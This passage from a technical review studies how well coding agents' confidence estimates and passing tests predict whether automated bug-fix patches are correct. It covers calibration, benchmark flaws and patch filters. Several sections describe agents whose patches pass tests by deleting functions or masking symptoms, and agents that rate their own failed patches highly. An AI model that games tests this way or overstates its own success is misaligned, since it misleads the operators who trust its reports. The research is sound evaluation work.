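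Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch may reassure the agent reviewing it. In a task involving dark mode in the browser qutebrowser, the agent first gave a 45% chance of success because the repair depended on knowing the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software qutebrowser is built on. After seeing a neat patch, it gave 82%, but the patch failed.

Looking for bugs can make a reviewer less overconfident. In another task, the book catalogue OpenLibrary had to return a new identifier in its search results. The patch, which also failed, added the identifier to the list of fields to fetch. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25%, because it noticed that a different function would drop the field before returning the results. Across all three models, looking for bugs reduced the share of failed patches rated 70% or higher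 from 72% to 45%. The longer review cost $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23, a negligible difference if a human review costs $150.

Estimates made during the work were little help in deciding when to stop. Claude's average estimate of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and GPT's fell from 67% to 47%. But confidence fell by similar amounts whether or not the patch eventually succeeded. Claude's fell slightly further on successful runs (46 points) than on failures (38 points), so a rule that stopped the runs with the largest drops would have cancelled some successful ones. Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 as the work progressed.

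Using a different model as the reviewer didn't solve the problem either. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini were each overconfident about both their own patches and the other's. GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%.

### Why rescaling fixes the average but not the ranking

Platt scaling corrects a model's estimates with a logistic curve. It converts each estimate p into its log-odds, x = ln(p/(1 − p)), and then computes:

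corrected estimate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ax + b))

The operator chooses a and b to fit past outcomes. Changing b moves all the estimates up or down, and changing a spreads them out or squeezes them together. If the original estimates barely predict success, the fitted value of a is close to zero, and every corrected estimate is close to the base rate.

For GPT, Platt scaling of the ordinary review's estimates cut ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. An operator could then trust the average estimate, which is useful because a team that expects 35% of its patches to work will plan differently from one that expects 73%. But scaling did not change the order of the patches, so the AUROC was still 0.58. Most of the corrected estimates probably sit near 0.35. With the earlier thresholds of 0.25 for proposing a patch and 0.90 for releasing it, nearly every patch would go to a reviewer, who could not rely on the estimates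 to decide which to read first.

Spiess and colleagues use the term "bucket collapse" for cases where nearly all the estimates land in one bin whose average matches the base rate. They also found it in program repair, where no confidence measure had a skill score above 0.05 on their two repair datasets after Platt scaling.

The prompt to look for bugs lowered GPT's ratings by 0.12 on failed patches and 0.11 on successful ones, a nearly uniform shift. Claude's ratings fell by 0.16 on failed patches and 0.08 on successful ones, and Gemini's fell by 0.18 and 0.05. Better ranking requires a larger drop on failed patches, as seen with Claude and Gemini, but neither model's difference is statistically significant with so few tasks.

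### Were the agents right and the tests wrong?

These results depend on the benchmark's tests, some of which are faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct patches because they check for details missing from the task description. In principle, the agents could have been right about patches that the benchmark counted as failures.

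To bound the effect of broken tasks, suppose that 30 of the 100 tasks were broken, that the benchmark wrongly failed every patch for them, and that every other grade was right. Each model's success rate would then rise by 30 percentage points, to 65% for GPT, 52% for Gemini and 57% for Claude. All three would still be overconfident, since their average estimates after the work were 73%, 77% and 61%.

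These assumptions favour the agents. OpenAI also found tests too weak to catch incomplete fixes, and an agent can write a bad patch for a broken task.

Claude's margin is thin, however. OpenAI's automated pipeline classed 27.4% of the tasks as broken, but its human reviewers classed 34.1% as broken. At the reviewers' rate, the same extreme assumptions would raise Claude's success to 61.1% and close the gap. Even at the lower rate, a random sample of 100 tasks could contain 34 broken ones by chance. Closing the gap would take 38 broken tasks for GPT and 55 for Gemini.

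Other audits give different counts. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an informal audit that puts unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, or 66%. That would be enough to close all three gaps if the benchmark had rejected a correct patch for every one of them, but the count is a poor estimate of such rejections because it includes any task whose own files changed. For 223 tasks, the only such change was to grading files, often just to run fewer unrelated tests.

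Faulty grades also make the estimates look worse at ranking patches, because some correct patches are counted as failures. Under the same 30% assumption, and if correct patches wrongly graded as failures received estimates similar to those for recognised correct patches, the AUROC for estimates made after the work would be about 0.65 for GPT (instead of 0.58), 0.58 for Claude and 0.52 for Gemini. Even with this generous correction, the estimates would be a weak guide to which patches to release.

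### When success rates rise

The models in that experiment are now old. OpenAI reports that the best success rate on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The systems that Dan and colleagues tested succeed on 87.2% to 99.4% of the 642 tasks in their cleaned-up version. Part of that rise comes from better tasks, but much of it comes from better models.

An old calibration can waste money if it is not updated when the repair model changes. Suppose a company corrected its system's estimates when 35% of patches worked, so nearly all the estimates are now close to 0.35. It then switches to a model that succeeds on 95% of its bugs but keeps the old correction, so every patch still goes to a reviewer. With the earlier figures ($600 saved by a correct repair, $150 for a review and $1,500 lost to a wrong release), reviewing each patch gains $420 on average, while releasing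 it without review gains $495, so the outdated correction wastes $75 per patch.

A correction based on easy tasks makes a system overconfident on hard ones, which is the more dangerous error. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 94.9% of the cleaned-up benchmark but only 30 of the 51 tasks in its hard subset. If a system assigned every Gemini patch a confidence of 0.95, all 51 patches for the hard subset would pass a threshold of 0.90, including 21 wrong ones. Dan and colleagues chose the hard tasks partly because several models failed them, which exaggerates the drop. Still, a team doesn't know whether its future bugs will resemble the full benchmark or the hard subset.

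Changing the software around the model can shift the success rate too. The open-weight model Inkling solved between 84.1% and 91.6% of the tasks, depending on which of three agent programs ran it. An operator therefore has to calibrate the whole system and check the calibration again after any major change.

When a system's success rate is high enough, some decisions don't require accurate estimates for individual patches. If 95% of its patches for minor bugs are correct, it can release all of them when the threshold is 0.90. But a success rate of 99.4% is still below the 0.999 needed when a wrong repair costs $150,000 and a review costs $150. To release any patches at that threshold, the system has to identify ones that are safer than its average. Testing whether it can do this becomes harder as the system improves, because it produces fewer failures to study. The best system in the new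 benchmark failed only four tasks, far too few to show whether low confidence predicts failure.

### Other ways to improve the estimates

Isotonic regression is a more flexible form of rescaling that fits a series of steps, which can rise but never fall, instead of a logistic curve. For System C, it would replace 0.90 with 0 and 0.99 with 1. Like Platt scaling, it can't reverse the order of two patches, though it can give them the same score. Spiess and colleagues avoided it because a method with so many adjustable steps can fit the noise in a small dataset.

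In tests by Spiess and colleagues, even Platt scaling could need more than 64 labelled examples to reach a positive skill score, and the results kept improving into the hundreds. Corrections fitted to one task also worked poorly on another. When a correction fitted to line completion was applied to function writing, the average skill score was −1.28, compared with 0.12 for a correction fitted to function writing itself. ECE rose from 0.08 to 0.54. A team that uses a correction fitted to a public benchmark could get worse estimates than if it had used its own success rate.

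Ensembles combine several estimates. Kaddour and colleagues took the lower of the estimates made before and after the work, which reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.32 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.31 for Claude. Taking the higher estimate worsened overconfidence but gave better ranking for both models, with AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.65. An operator could rank by the higher estimate and then rescale it, but the ranking advantage may be noise because the test had only 100 tasks.

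Agreement between models was weak evidence that they were right. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When the models looked for bugs in finished patches, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those. Requiring several models to approve a release adds little protection if they tend to make the same mistakes.

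Developers can also train a model to give better estimates. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani and colleagues (2025) include calibration in the reward for reinforcement learning. A reward that subtracts the squared gap between confidence and outcome, like the one described earlier, is a Brier score applied to a single answer. It penalises overconfidence and rewards a model for telling good answers from bad ones, which rescaling can't do. For repair, it is difficult to get enough reliable outcomes to train on. Kaddour and colleagues point out that developers would need costly human labels or substitutes that may not capture real success.

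A single confidence estimate for a long patch also doesn't show the reviewer which lines are likely to be wrong. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, estimate the chance that each line is wrong. They had GPT-4o and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder, write functions, then used stronger models to find the smallest change that made each failed function pass its tests. They counted the lines that had to change as wrong.

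The best method tested was a probe, a small trained classifier that reads a language model's internal representation of the code. The model it reads can be much smaller than the one that wrote the code. On lines of code written by GPT-4o, a probe using a model with half a billion parameters reached a skill score of 0.17 before rescaling. Token probabilities scored −0.34, agreement among samples −0.13 and stated confidence −0.18. Platt scaling narrowed the differences, raising stated confidence to 0.17 and the probe to 0.19.

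The probe did much worse on unfamiliar code. When Gros and Devanbu trained it on three collections of programming problems and tested it on functions from popular GitHub projects, its skill score for GPT-4o's lines was 0.06, or 0.08 after rescaling. Some of its earlier success may have come from identifying which collection a line came from, since GPT-4o solved 85% of the problems in one and 24% in another.

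Line-level estimates would also miss some faults. In the OpenLibrary repair, the lines in the patch were fine, but the patch didn't change a function that it should have changed.

### Confidence in vulnerable code

A patch can work as intended and still be vulnerable to attack. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) tested whether models can detect such vulnerabilities. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next, all well behind the current leading models, generated 36,000 solutions to 100 Python tasks chosen to elicit security mistakes. A solution counted as secure only if it passed its functional tests and withstood an attack.

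The models were again overconfident. GPT-4o-mini's stated confidence in the security of its code had an average ECE of 0.46, Gemini's 0.25 and Qwen's 0.41. Token probabilities were much worse, at about 0.80. Agreement among 20 samples had an ECE of almost zero, but only because the researchers defined agreement as the share of samples that passed the security check. A system can't compute that share without having the check, and the share gives all 20 samples the same score.

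Siddiq and colleagues use "false trust" for insecure code with a confidence of at least 0.80. They report that it made up 33.9% of GPT-4o-mini's solutions and take this to mean that about a third of the model's high-confidence code is insecure, but the figure is a share of all its solutions, including those with low confidence. At most 14.9% of the solutions were secure at any setting. Even if every secure solution were rated 0.80 or higher, an operator who released everything with such a rating would find that roughly 69% of the released code was insecure.

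The models' estimates were worse on real repairs, when they were asked to patch 125 known vulnerabilities in larger projects. For GPT-4o-mini, 83.2% of the patches were insecure and rated at least 0.80, and 16.4% were secure, so nearly every insecure patch had a high rating. For the other two models, about four in five insecure patches did. Some patches counted as insecure because they didn't build, which an automated system would notice. But even among the patches that did build, expected calibration error (ECE) was about 0.50 for all three models.

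Running the functional tests before using the confidence estimate reduced GPT-4o-mini's expected calibration error on the simpler tasks from 0.46 to 0.29, but the tests rejected 64% of its solutions. The model's confidence ratings for the remaining solutions didn't change. The error fell because removing broken code raised the share of solutions that were secure, which brought that share closer to the model's inflated confidence.

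Siddiq and colleagues also used corrected estimates to decide which solutions to repair. They corrected the functional estimates with isotonic regression and the security estimates with logistic regression, which also took into account how often the code used risky features such as Python's "eval". If the corrected security estimate was below 0.50, the model tried to repair its code up to three times, stopping early if the estimate reached 0.50. At most 2.4% of the flagged solutions became secure. For GPT-4o-mini and Qwen, the process also broke about 70% of the programs that had worked.

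Expected calibration error (ECE) rose for all three models as they revised their code, from 0.22 to 0.74 for Qwen. The calibration corrections were based on the models' first attempts, and the revised code may have been too different for those corrections to be reliable. Stopping when the estimate passes a threshold can add to the error, because it favours code that scores well whether or not it is safer. A repair system that revises its patches until they clear a release threshold runs the same risk, so its operator should calibrate the estimates on the final patches.

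## How much do passing tests prove about a patch?

Tests provide evidence about a patch without relying on a model's opinion of its own work. A patch that passes its tests is more likely to be correct than one that fails, but how much more likely depends on how often wrong patches also pass. Agent studies from 2024 and 2025 suggest that between a tenth and a third of the patches that passed a popular benchmark's tests were wrong.

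### How a wrong patch passes

A test checks what a program does with particular inputs, so a patch can pass every test and still be wrong for other inputs. Researchers call this overfitting. In the crudest case, the patch hard-codes the expected answer for the test's input. More often, it removes the symptom without fixing the cause.

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, describe a crash in the programming language PHP. The range() function, which lists the values between two endpoints, crashed on range(9.9, []) because it treated the empty list as text. PHP's developers corrected the faulty condition. A more defensive patch raises an error just before the crashing line unless both endpoints are text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But PHP allows one endpoint to be a number and the other text, as in range(9.9,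 '0'), and the defensive patch rejects that call. Only a test that the developers added with their own fix distinguishes the two patches.

A patch can also pass by removing the function that fails. *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair system entered in a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Some of the system's agents quickly produced patches that deleted a function or returned from it early, and these passed when a project had few tests of what the function was meant to do. The system submitted the first patch that passed, so these fast, poor agents would have supplied most of its patches. The team therefore first ran the agents that were more often right.

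### What the early tools did

*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined patches from GenProg and two similar tools, RSRepair and AE. GenProg's developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects in C programs, but GenProg had correctly repaired only two. For 37 of the 55, none of the patches gave correct outputs even on the tests. These patches had passed because some of the test scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error.

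Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or returning early from a function. Some patches opened new security holes. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, and it found correct patches for three defects, at least as many as any of the other tools. When they repeated the GenProg runs that had led to wrong patches, using corrected scripts and stronger tests, GenProg produced no patches, correct or incorrect.

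*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) measured overfitting on 998 faulty versions of six small C programs, all written by students for a course. The repair tools used the instructor's tests to produce patches, and the researchers graded the patches with a separate set of tests, mostly generated from a model solution. The median GenProg patch passed all of the instructor's tests and 75% of the others. If a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were more likely to make it worse than better, which is worrying for mature software. The students' own fixes also overfitted, and the tools' patches did no worse.

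More thorough tests led to better patches in that experiment. *High-Quality Automated Program Repair* (2021) found that they led to very slightly worse ones, so high coverage (the share of the code that the tests run) is a doubtful reason to trust a patch that passes. Across the four tools in the 2021 paper, between 13.8% and 41.6% of patches passed every test in an independent set.

### Passing patches from newer agents

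SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software engineers screened to exclude vague descriptions and unfair tests. An agent sees the issue but not the tests that will grade its patch, so it can't fit the patch to them as directly as GenProg did.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) studied 877 passing patches from three agents. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the project's developers changed when they fixed the issue. When the researchers ran all of a project's test files, 7.8% of the passing patches failed a test that the developers' own patch passed.

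PatchDiff uses a language model to write tests that pass with one patch and fail with another. It found that the agent's patch behaved differently from the developers' patch in 29.6% of cases. One case involved SymPy, a mathematics library that wrongly rejected points for having imaginary coordinates when a setting called "evaluate" was off. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off, which stopped the false errors but also made SymPy accept points that really did have imaginary coordinates.

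Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the differing patches and judged 22 wrong and four correct. They couldn't decide on the other 51 because the issue didn't specify the behaviour in question. Half of the 22 wrong patches had passed every test in the project. From this sample, they estimate that 11% of all passing patches were wrong, counting none of the undecided cases as errors. Counting all of them as errors would raise the figure to about 31%. *SWE-Bench+* (2024), an earlier check by hand, classed 12.5% of an older agent's passing patches as incorrect and another 9.8% as incomplete.

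Even by the 11% estimate, a system that released every passing patch would be right about 89% of the time, just below the 0.90 threshold in the earlier example.

For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three software projects review 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided the AI acceptance rates by 68% to allow for this inconsistency. After the adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

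Half is too high an estimate of the share of patches that were wrong. Maintainers could reject a patch for failing to solve the problem or breaking other code, but also for being long-winded or ignoring the project's conventions. A working patch with only these last two faults does little of the harm that L measures, though it may make later repairs harder. The agents also had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor could have revised the patch. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and its successors may do better.

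### When tests reject correct patches

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) looked for the opposite error, tests that reject correct patches. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. For example, the tests for one task from the code checker pylint import a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One SymPy task describes only one of the three faults that the original developers fixed, but its tests cover all three.

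The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for a strong model, and OpenAI didn't audit the others. It comes to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. METR's maintainers found far fewer unfair rejections. They looked at 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue. Both results can be right, because a test that could reject a correct patch may have been run only on wrong ones. A benchmark can also accept wrong patches as well as reject correct ones. In OpenAI's later audit of SWE-bench Pro, human reviewers picked tests that check too little as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks.

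In live repair, nobody has written tests for the coming fix, so hidden tests that require a particular function name are less of a problem. But existing tests can still require behaviour that ought to change. If a test in the payment service requires an error message whenever the card is missing, a patch that refunds the customer another way will fail it, and a system that discards every failing patch would reject the right repair. Letting the agent edit the test would solve this, but the agent could then weaken good tests too.

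### How far a pass should raise confidence

Suppose a system's patches are correct 30% of the time. Correct patches pass the tests 95% of the time and wrong ones 25% of the time. Out of 1,000 patches, 285 of the 300 correct ones pass, as do 175 of the 700 wrong ones. A passing patch therefore has a 285/460 chance of being correct, or about 62%. In general, if p is the confidence before the test, a is the share of correct patches that pass and b is the share of wrong patches that pass:

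confidence after a pass = pa ÷ (pa + (1 − p)b)

A failure lowers the confidence to about 3%, since only 15 of the 540 failing patches are correct.

Each pass multiplies the odds that the patch is correct by a/b, here 3.8. If further checks were equally good and independent of the first, confidence would rise to 86% after two passes, 96% after three, 98.9% after four and 99.7% after five. Reaching a 99% threshold would therefore take five passes, and reaching 99.9% would take six.

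How often a system is right before testing matters as much as the test itself. For a system that is right only 11% of the time, the same single pass would raise confidence to 32%. Catching more wrong patches also helps more than rejecting fewer correct ones. In the earlier example, a pass would raise confidence to 63% instead of 62% if the tests passed every correct patch, and to 89% if they passed 5% of wrong patches instead of 25%.

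The benchmark results give a rough estimate of b, the probability that a wrong patch passes the tests. If 11% of the 877 passing patches were wrong, and every patch that failed was also wrong, then about 13% of the wrong patches passed. With tests of that quality, a pass would raise a system's confidence in a patch from 30% to about 76%.

Passing tests are weaker evidence when an agent has made several attempts. Suppose it submits five wrong patches, each with an independent 25% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 76%. An operator who sees only the patch that passed, and applies the formula as if it were the first attempt, will trust it too much. Either the calculation must include the number of attempts, or the system must run a new test on the patch that passed.

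### Tests from the model that wrote the patch

Five independent checks are hard to find. Many of the tests in a suite of 1,000 run the same code and leave the same gaps, so the suite provides fewer than 1,000 separate pieces of evidence. Tests written by the model that wrote the patch can also share the patch's misunderstanding of the problem. If a model treats the refund report as a request to stop the crash, it may write a patch that skips the refund and then a test that checks only for a crash, which the patch passes.

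In the running example, suppose that among patches that passed the first check, 90% of the wrong ones and 95% of the correct ones also pass the model's own test. Passing this second test raises confidence in a patch from 62% to only 63%, whereas passing an independent check would raise it to 86%.

Adding more of these tests may not help either. Suppose that in 5% of the wrong patches, the model misread the task and repeats the same mistake in every test it writes. Those 35 patches will pass no matter how many tests there are. Even if all 300 correct patches also pass, confidence in a passing patch can't exceed 300/335, or just under 90%.

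A check is also weaker evidence when the agent can run it while working. Le and colleagues found that giving the agent instructions for building and testing a project raised the share of C and C++ patches that stopped the known crash by about 20%, but didn't bring the patches closer to what the developers intended. The instructions are still worth giving because the agent needs some way to find its mistakes, but the operator should keep other tests back for the final judgement.

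Tests are more independent of a patch when someone writes them from the bug report before the patch exists. A second model is a weaker safeguard than a person who knows the software, because the three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested often made the same wrong prediction.

### What different checks leave open

| Check | What a pass supports | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Regression tests | Behaviour that the old tests cover still works | Whether the fault is gone, and any behaviour without a test |
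| Test that reproduces the fault | The known failing input no longer fails | Other routes to the fault, and whether the function still does its job |
| Fuzzing after the patch | Many generated inputs cause no crash | Wrong results without a crash, and inputs the fuzzer never reached |
| Static analysis | The code contains none of the errors the tool looks for | Whether the program does what its users need |
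| Differential testing | Two versions agree on the inputs tried | Mistakes the versions share, and which one is right when they differ |
| Proof | The program meets its written specification for every input the proof covers | Whether the specification is what people want |

Regression tests can't show that a patch fixes anything, because the faulty program usually passes them too. A patch that changes only a comment usually passes them as well. A test that reproduces the fault rejects that patch but may accept one that deletes the function containing the fault. Using both kinds of test catches more bad patches than using twice as many of either kind, because they tend to miss different mistakes.

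A passing reproduction test is evidence for a patch only if the test failed before the patch. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) also requires the fault to return when the patch is reverted, which rules out some accidental change in the test environment as the reason for the pass. All 23 of its patches met this standard, but the results come from the agent's own account, and the researchers didn't rerun the tests. A repair system should run such checks outside the agent. Faults that depend on timing need repeated runs, and Le and colleagues use ten. Ten runs would still miss a fault that appears in one run out of five about 11% of the time.

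Fuzzing feeds a program many generated inputs to look for crashes. After a patch, it can try variations on the input that caused the original crash. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) warns that a patch can pass fuzzing, the crash test and the developers' tests while the fault remains reachable by another path. A more targeted search attacks the patch itself. *P2Patch* (2026), which covers 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java programs, reports that in 41% of runs such attacks got past a patch the system had already accepted. A successful attack gives the system a new failing input to use in its next repair. If no attack succeeds, the paper claims only that the patch has survived a limited search.

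Static analysis examines code without running it, so it can find mistakes in branches that no test reaches. One of the wrong patches that Wang and colleagues found tried to catch a type of error that the code had never defined. The tests missed this because they didn't run that branch, but a simple check for undefined names would catch it. Static analysis is much less useful for the refund crash. It might warn that the card could be null, but the patch that skips the refund would remove the warning just as a correct patch would.

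Differential testing is harder in live use than on a benchmark, because there is no developers' patch to compare with. A system can instead compare the patched program with the old one, or compare two candidate patches. In the first case, any difference unrelated to the fault is suspicious. In either case, the system can ask a person about an input on which the two versions differ. For the PHP patches, it would ask whether range(9.9, '0') should work, which a PHP developer could answer much faster than they could review both patches. The 51 cases that Wang and colleagues left undecided suggest that an outsider often couldn't answer such questions.

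A proof covers inputs that nobody thought to test, but it requires a precise specification. Qi and colleagues point to AutoFix-E, a tool for the language Eiffel, in which programmers write, alongside the code, the conditions each function must meet. Few existing programs have such conditions. Smith and colleagues found in 2014 that only 43 of 4,685 Python-related packages in Debian, a version of Linux, depended on the most popular library for writing them. A bad patch can also satisfy the specification. For example, the patch that skips the refund satisfies a specification that requires only that the program never use a null card. To exclude that patch, someone has to specify that every accepted refund reaches the customer. An ordinary test of that condition with a deleted card would also have caught the patch.

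## Does letting a system decline bugs and withhold patches help?

Since tests let some wrong patches through, a repair system can also decline bugs it will probably fail to fix and withhold patches that look doubtful. When Google tried both, the success rate of the remaining patches rose from 11% to 53%. At that setting, however, the system could show patches for only 12 of 174 bugs.

### Google's two filters

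Cambronero and colleagues tested the filters on the 174 human-reported bugs described earlier, with 20 attempts at each.

The first filter decides whether to attempt a bug, using the usual threshold of 0.5. Its model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads the bug report but not the code. Four of the researchers wrote guidelines for the prompt after reading 50 other bug reports and noting what made a bug look fixable: a clear problem, a precise location in the code, a small local fix, an easy way to reproduce the fault, and a report that needs no outside information. Among the bugs that passed the filter, first-attempt success was 17% without these guidelines and 21% with them.

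Bug reports that passed averaged 1,239 characters, compared with 772 for the others, and contained more names of functions and variables. Engineers may therefore be able to make the agent more likely to try a bug by writing a fuller report, although bugs with fuller reports may also just be easier.

The second filter makes the show decision, in four steps:

1. The system builds the patched program, runs the tests that depend directly on the changed files, and rejects any patch that fails.
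2. It rejects the patch if the last test command that the agent ran ended in failure.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the bug report and the original versions of the files that the agent edited. It then writes a "fix specification", a list of properties that a good fix should have, without seeing the real fix.
4. In a second call, the model reads the bug report, the patch, the agent's test results and the specification. It returns a verdict (fixed or not fixed), an explanation and a score.

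For the refund crash, a good specification would require that the customer receive the money, so the patch that skips the refund would fail the fourth step. The patch would pass that step if the specification only required the crash to stop.

Writing the specification first helped the model reject far more of the wrong patches. Without one, the model judged the whole record of the agent's work and rejected only 7% of the wrong patches. With a specification, it rejected 58% of them, along with 24% of the correct ones. Of the patches it accepted, 30% passed the hidden test, compared with 19% of all the patches that had built and passed the existing tests.

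### How the patch score works

A patch with a negative verdict gets a score of 0. For a positive verdict, the score is the exponential of the average log probability of the tokens in the model's response:

score = exp((ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n)

This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A four-token response with token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 would score about 0.62.

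Cambronero and colleagues say that the score is not a well-defined probability. The response includes the explanation, so the score would change if the model worded the same explanation more or less predictably. They therefore use the score only to rank patches, with cutoffs at the top quarter or top tenth.

In two of their examples, a correct patch and a wrong one received nearly the same score. The correct patch, which skipped a data request when there was nothing to fetch, scored 0.65. The wrong patch scored 0.63, high enough to be in the top tenth. It was meant to fix an amount field that showed unnecessary decimals after a customer spent reward points, but the agent turned off the decimals everywhere the amount appeared. The specification identified the right function but didn't limit the change to reward points, so the model approved the patch.

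The third patch, also wrong, scored 0.60. It was meant to send some test results to a different page, but the agent guessed wrong about which data field marked those results, and the specification contained the same mistake. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both, so the specification was no more independent of the patch than a test by the same model would have been. Cambronero and colleagues think a little human feedback could often correct such mistakes.

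### What the filters gained and lost

The researchers measure the result with "filtered success". For a single patch per bug, they take the share of a bug's surviving patches that are correct, then average this share over bugs with at least one surviving patch. A bug is left out of the average if the system declines it or withholds all its patches. The measure therefore has no penalty for withholding, and a filter that showed one correct patch and nothing else would score 100%.

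The last two columns of the table show what the measure leaves out, assuming a reviewer sees one randomly chosen surviving patch for each remaining bug.

| Filters | Bugs left | Filtered success | Correct patches shown | Wrong patches shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% | 20 | 154 |
| Abstention | 39 | 21% | 8 | 31 |
| Abstention and a positive verdict | 33 | 29% | 10 | 23 |
| Abstention and the top quarter of scores | 25 | 35% | 9 | 16 |
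| Abstention and the top tenth of scores | 12 | 53% | 6 | 6 |

Abstention removes most of the wrong patches, but it also rejects most of the bugs the agent can fix. The agent fixed 47 of the 174 bugs at least once in 20 attempts, and abstention kept only about 17 of those. The verdict then discards bad attempts at a bug and leaves better ones to choose from, which slightly raises the number of correct patches while showing fewer patches overall.

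The best setting depends on how much a review costs. If a correct repair saves $600 and a review costs $150, as before, reviewing a patch for all 174 bugs loses about $14,300. Abstention alone reduces the loss to about $900. Adding the verdict produces a gain of about $800, which rises to about $1,500 if the system keeps only the top quarter and $2,000 if it keeps only the top tenth. If a review costs less than about $110, the top quarter gains more than the top tenth, and below about $60 the plain verdict gains more than either. Below about $40, the team would do best with no filter, assuming wrong patches do no harm beyond the time spent reading them. Google filters patches partly because wrong ones also make developers trust automated changes less.

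The strict settings also withhold most of the system's correct patches. When each bug has equal weight, the validator shows a correct patch 54% of the time if it requires only a positive verdict, 36% with the top-quarter cutoff and 16% with the top-tenth cutoff. The loss is smaller when counted by attempts. The share of attempts that were both correct and accepted fell by about 7 percentage points at the strictest setting, from 11% to 4%. This suggests that the remaining patches come mostly from bugs the agent fixes often, which may be the ones engineers need least help with.

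The 53% is also imprecise. If a reviewer saw one patch for each of 12 bugs and six were correct, the 95% interval would run from about 21% to 79%. The abstract that Cambronero and colleagues posted on Google's research site gives a combined gain of 29 percentage points, while the full paper gives 39. The larger figure matches a rise from 14% to 53%, where 14% is the success rate after removing patches that fail to build or fail the existing tests.

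The two filters did more together than either did alone. The top-tenth cutoff raised filtered success to 29% without abstention and 53% with it. Abstention helped even though the validator also reads the bug report. Cambronero and colleagues suggest that seeing the patch makes the validator more likely to accept it, whereas the abstention model can assess only the quality of the report. Kaddour and colleagues suspected the same effect when their agents became no better at predicting success after seeing a patch.

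### Bugs that machines report

The 198 null pointer bugs in Google's live deployment came from monitoring tools, so only the second filter applied. Code owners judged the patches, and the researchers judged those that no owner had seen. Of the patches that passed the build and tests, 38% were acceptable. Filtering by the verdict alone barely changed this share, but the top-quarter cutoff raised it to 46% and the top-tenth cutoff to 62%.

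The last set contained 50 bugs found by sanitizers, tools that watch a running program for faults such as memory errors. Their reports include a test that reproduces the fault, and half of the patches that passed this test were acceptable. The top-tenth cutoff raised the rate to 62%, and the version without a specification raised it slightly more, to 65%. Showing reviewers four patches that had passed the reproduction test gave a 74% chance that at least one was right, higher than with validation. But at $150 per review, reviewing all four would cost $600, as much as a correct repair saves.

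Validation didn't help with data races, in which threads use the same data at the same time without proper coordination. For these 17 bugs, the reproduction test alone multiplied the success rate by 3.1, and adding validation lowered that to between 2.4 and 3.0, depending on the cutoff. Cambronero and colleagues suspect that many patches stop the race by adding a lock, but that some of these locks cover too much code and make other threads wait. A model that checks only whether the patch fixes the bug will approve it, but a developer may still reject it. Validation also didn't help with the 13 bugs involving uninitialised values, the next largest group. The other groups had at most six bugs each, too few to support a conclusion.

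A data race patch that passes its reproduction test therefore gets little useful screening before a person sees it.

### Filters at Waterloo and Meta

BouncerBench, a benchmark from Mathews and Nagappan, tests the same two decisions on public code. A model must reject the vague tickets described earlier and the wrong patches among 642 that various agents had submitted to SWE-bench. Tests had already shown that 405 of these patches (63%) were wrong.

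Most models rejected very few tickets or patches. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected 4% of the vague tickets and 8% of the wrong patches. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, rejected 27% of the vague tickets and 46% of the wrong patches. It also rejected 5% of the clear tickets and 13% of the correct patches.

Mathews and Nagappan also ran o4-mini inside Codex, a coding agent that could read the repository. This raised the share of wrong patches caught to 61%. Of the 137 patch verdicts that changed, 94 changed for the better, and in most of those the agent had looked something up. On tickets, the agent did slightly worse than the plain model and rarely looked at the code. A full run on both tasks cost about $27, or roughly one cent per judgement, which is negligible compared with the cost of a review.

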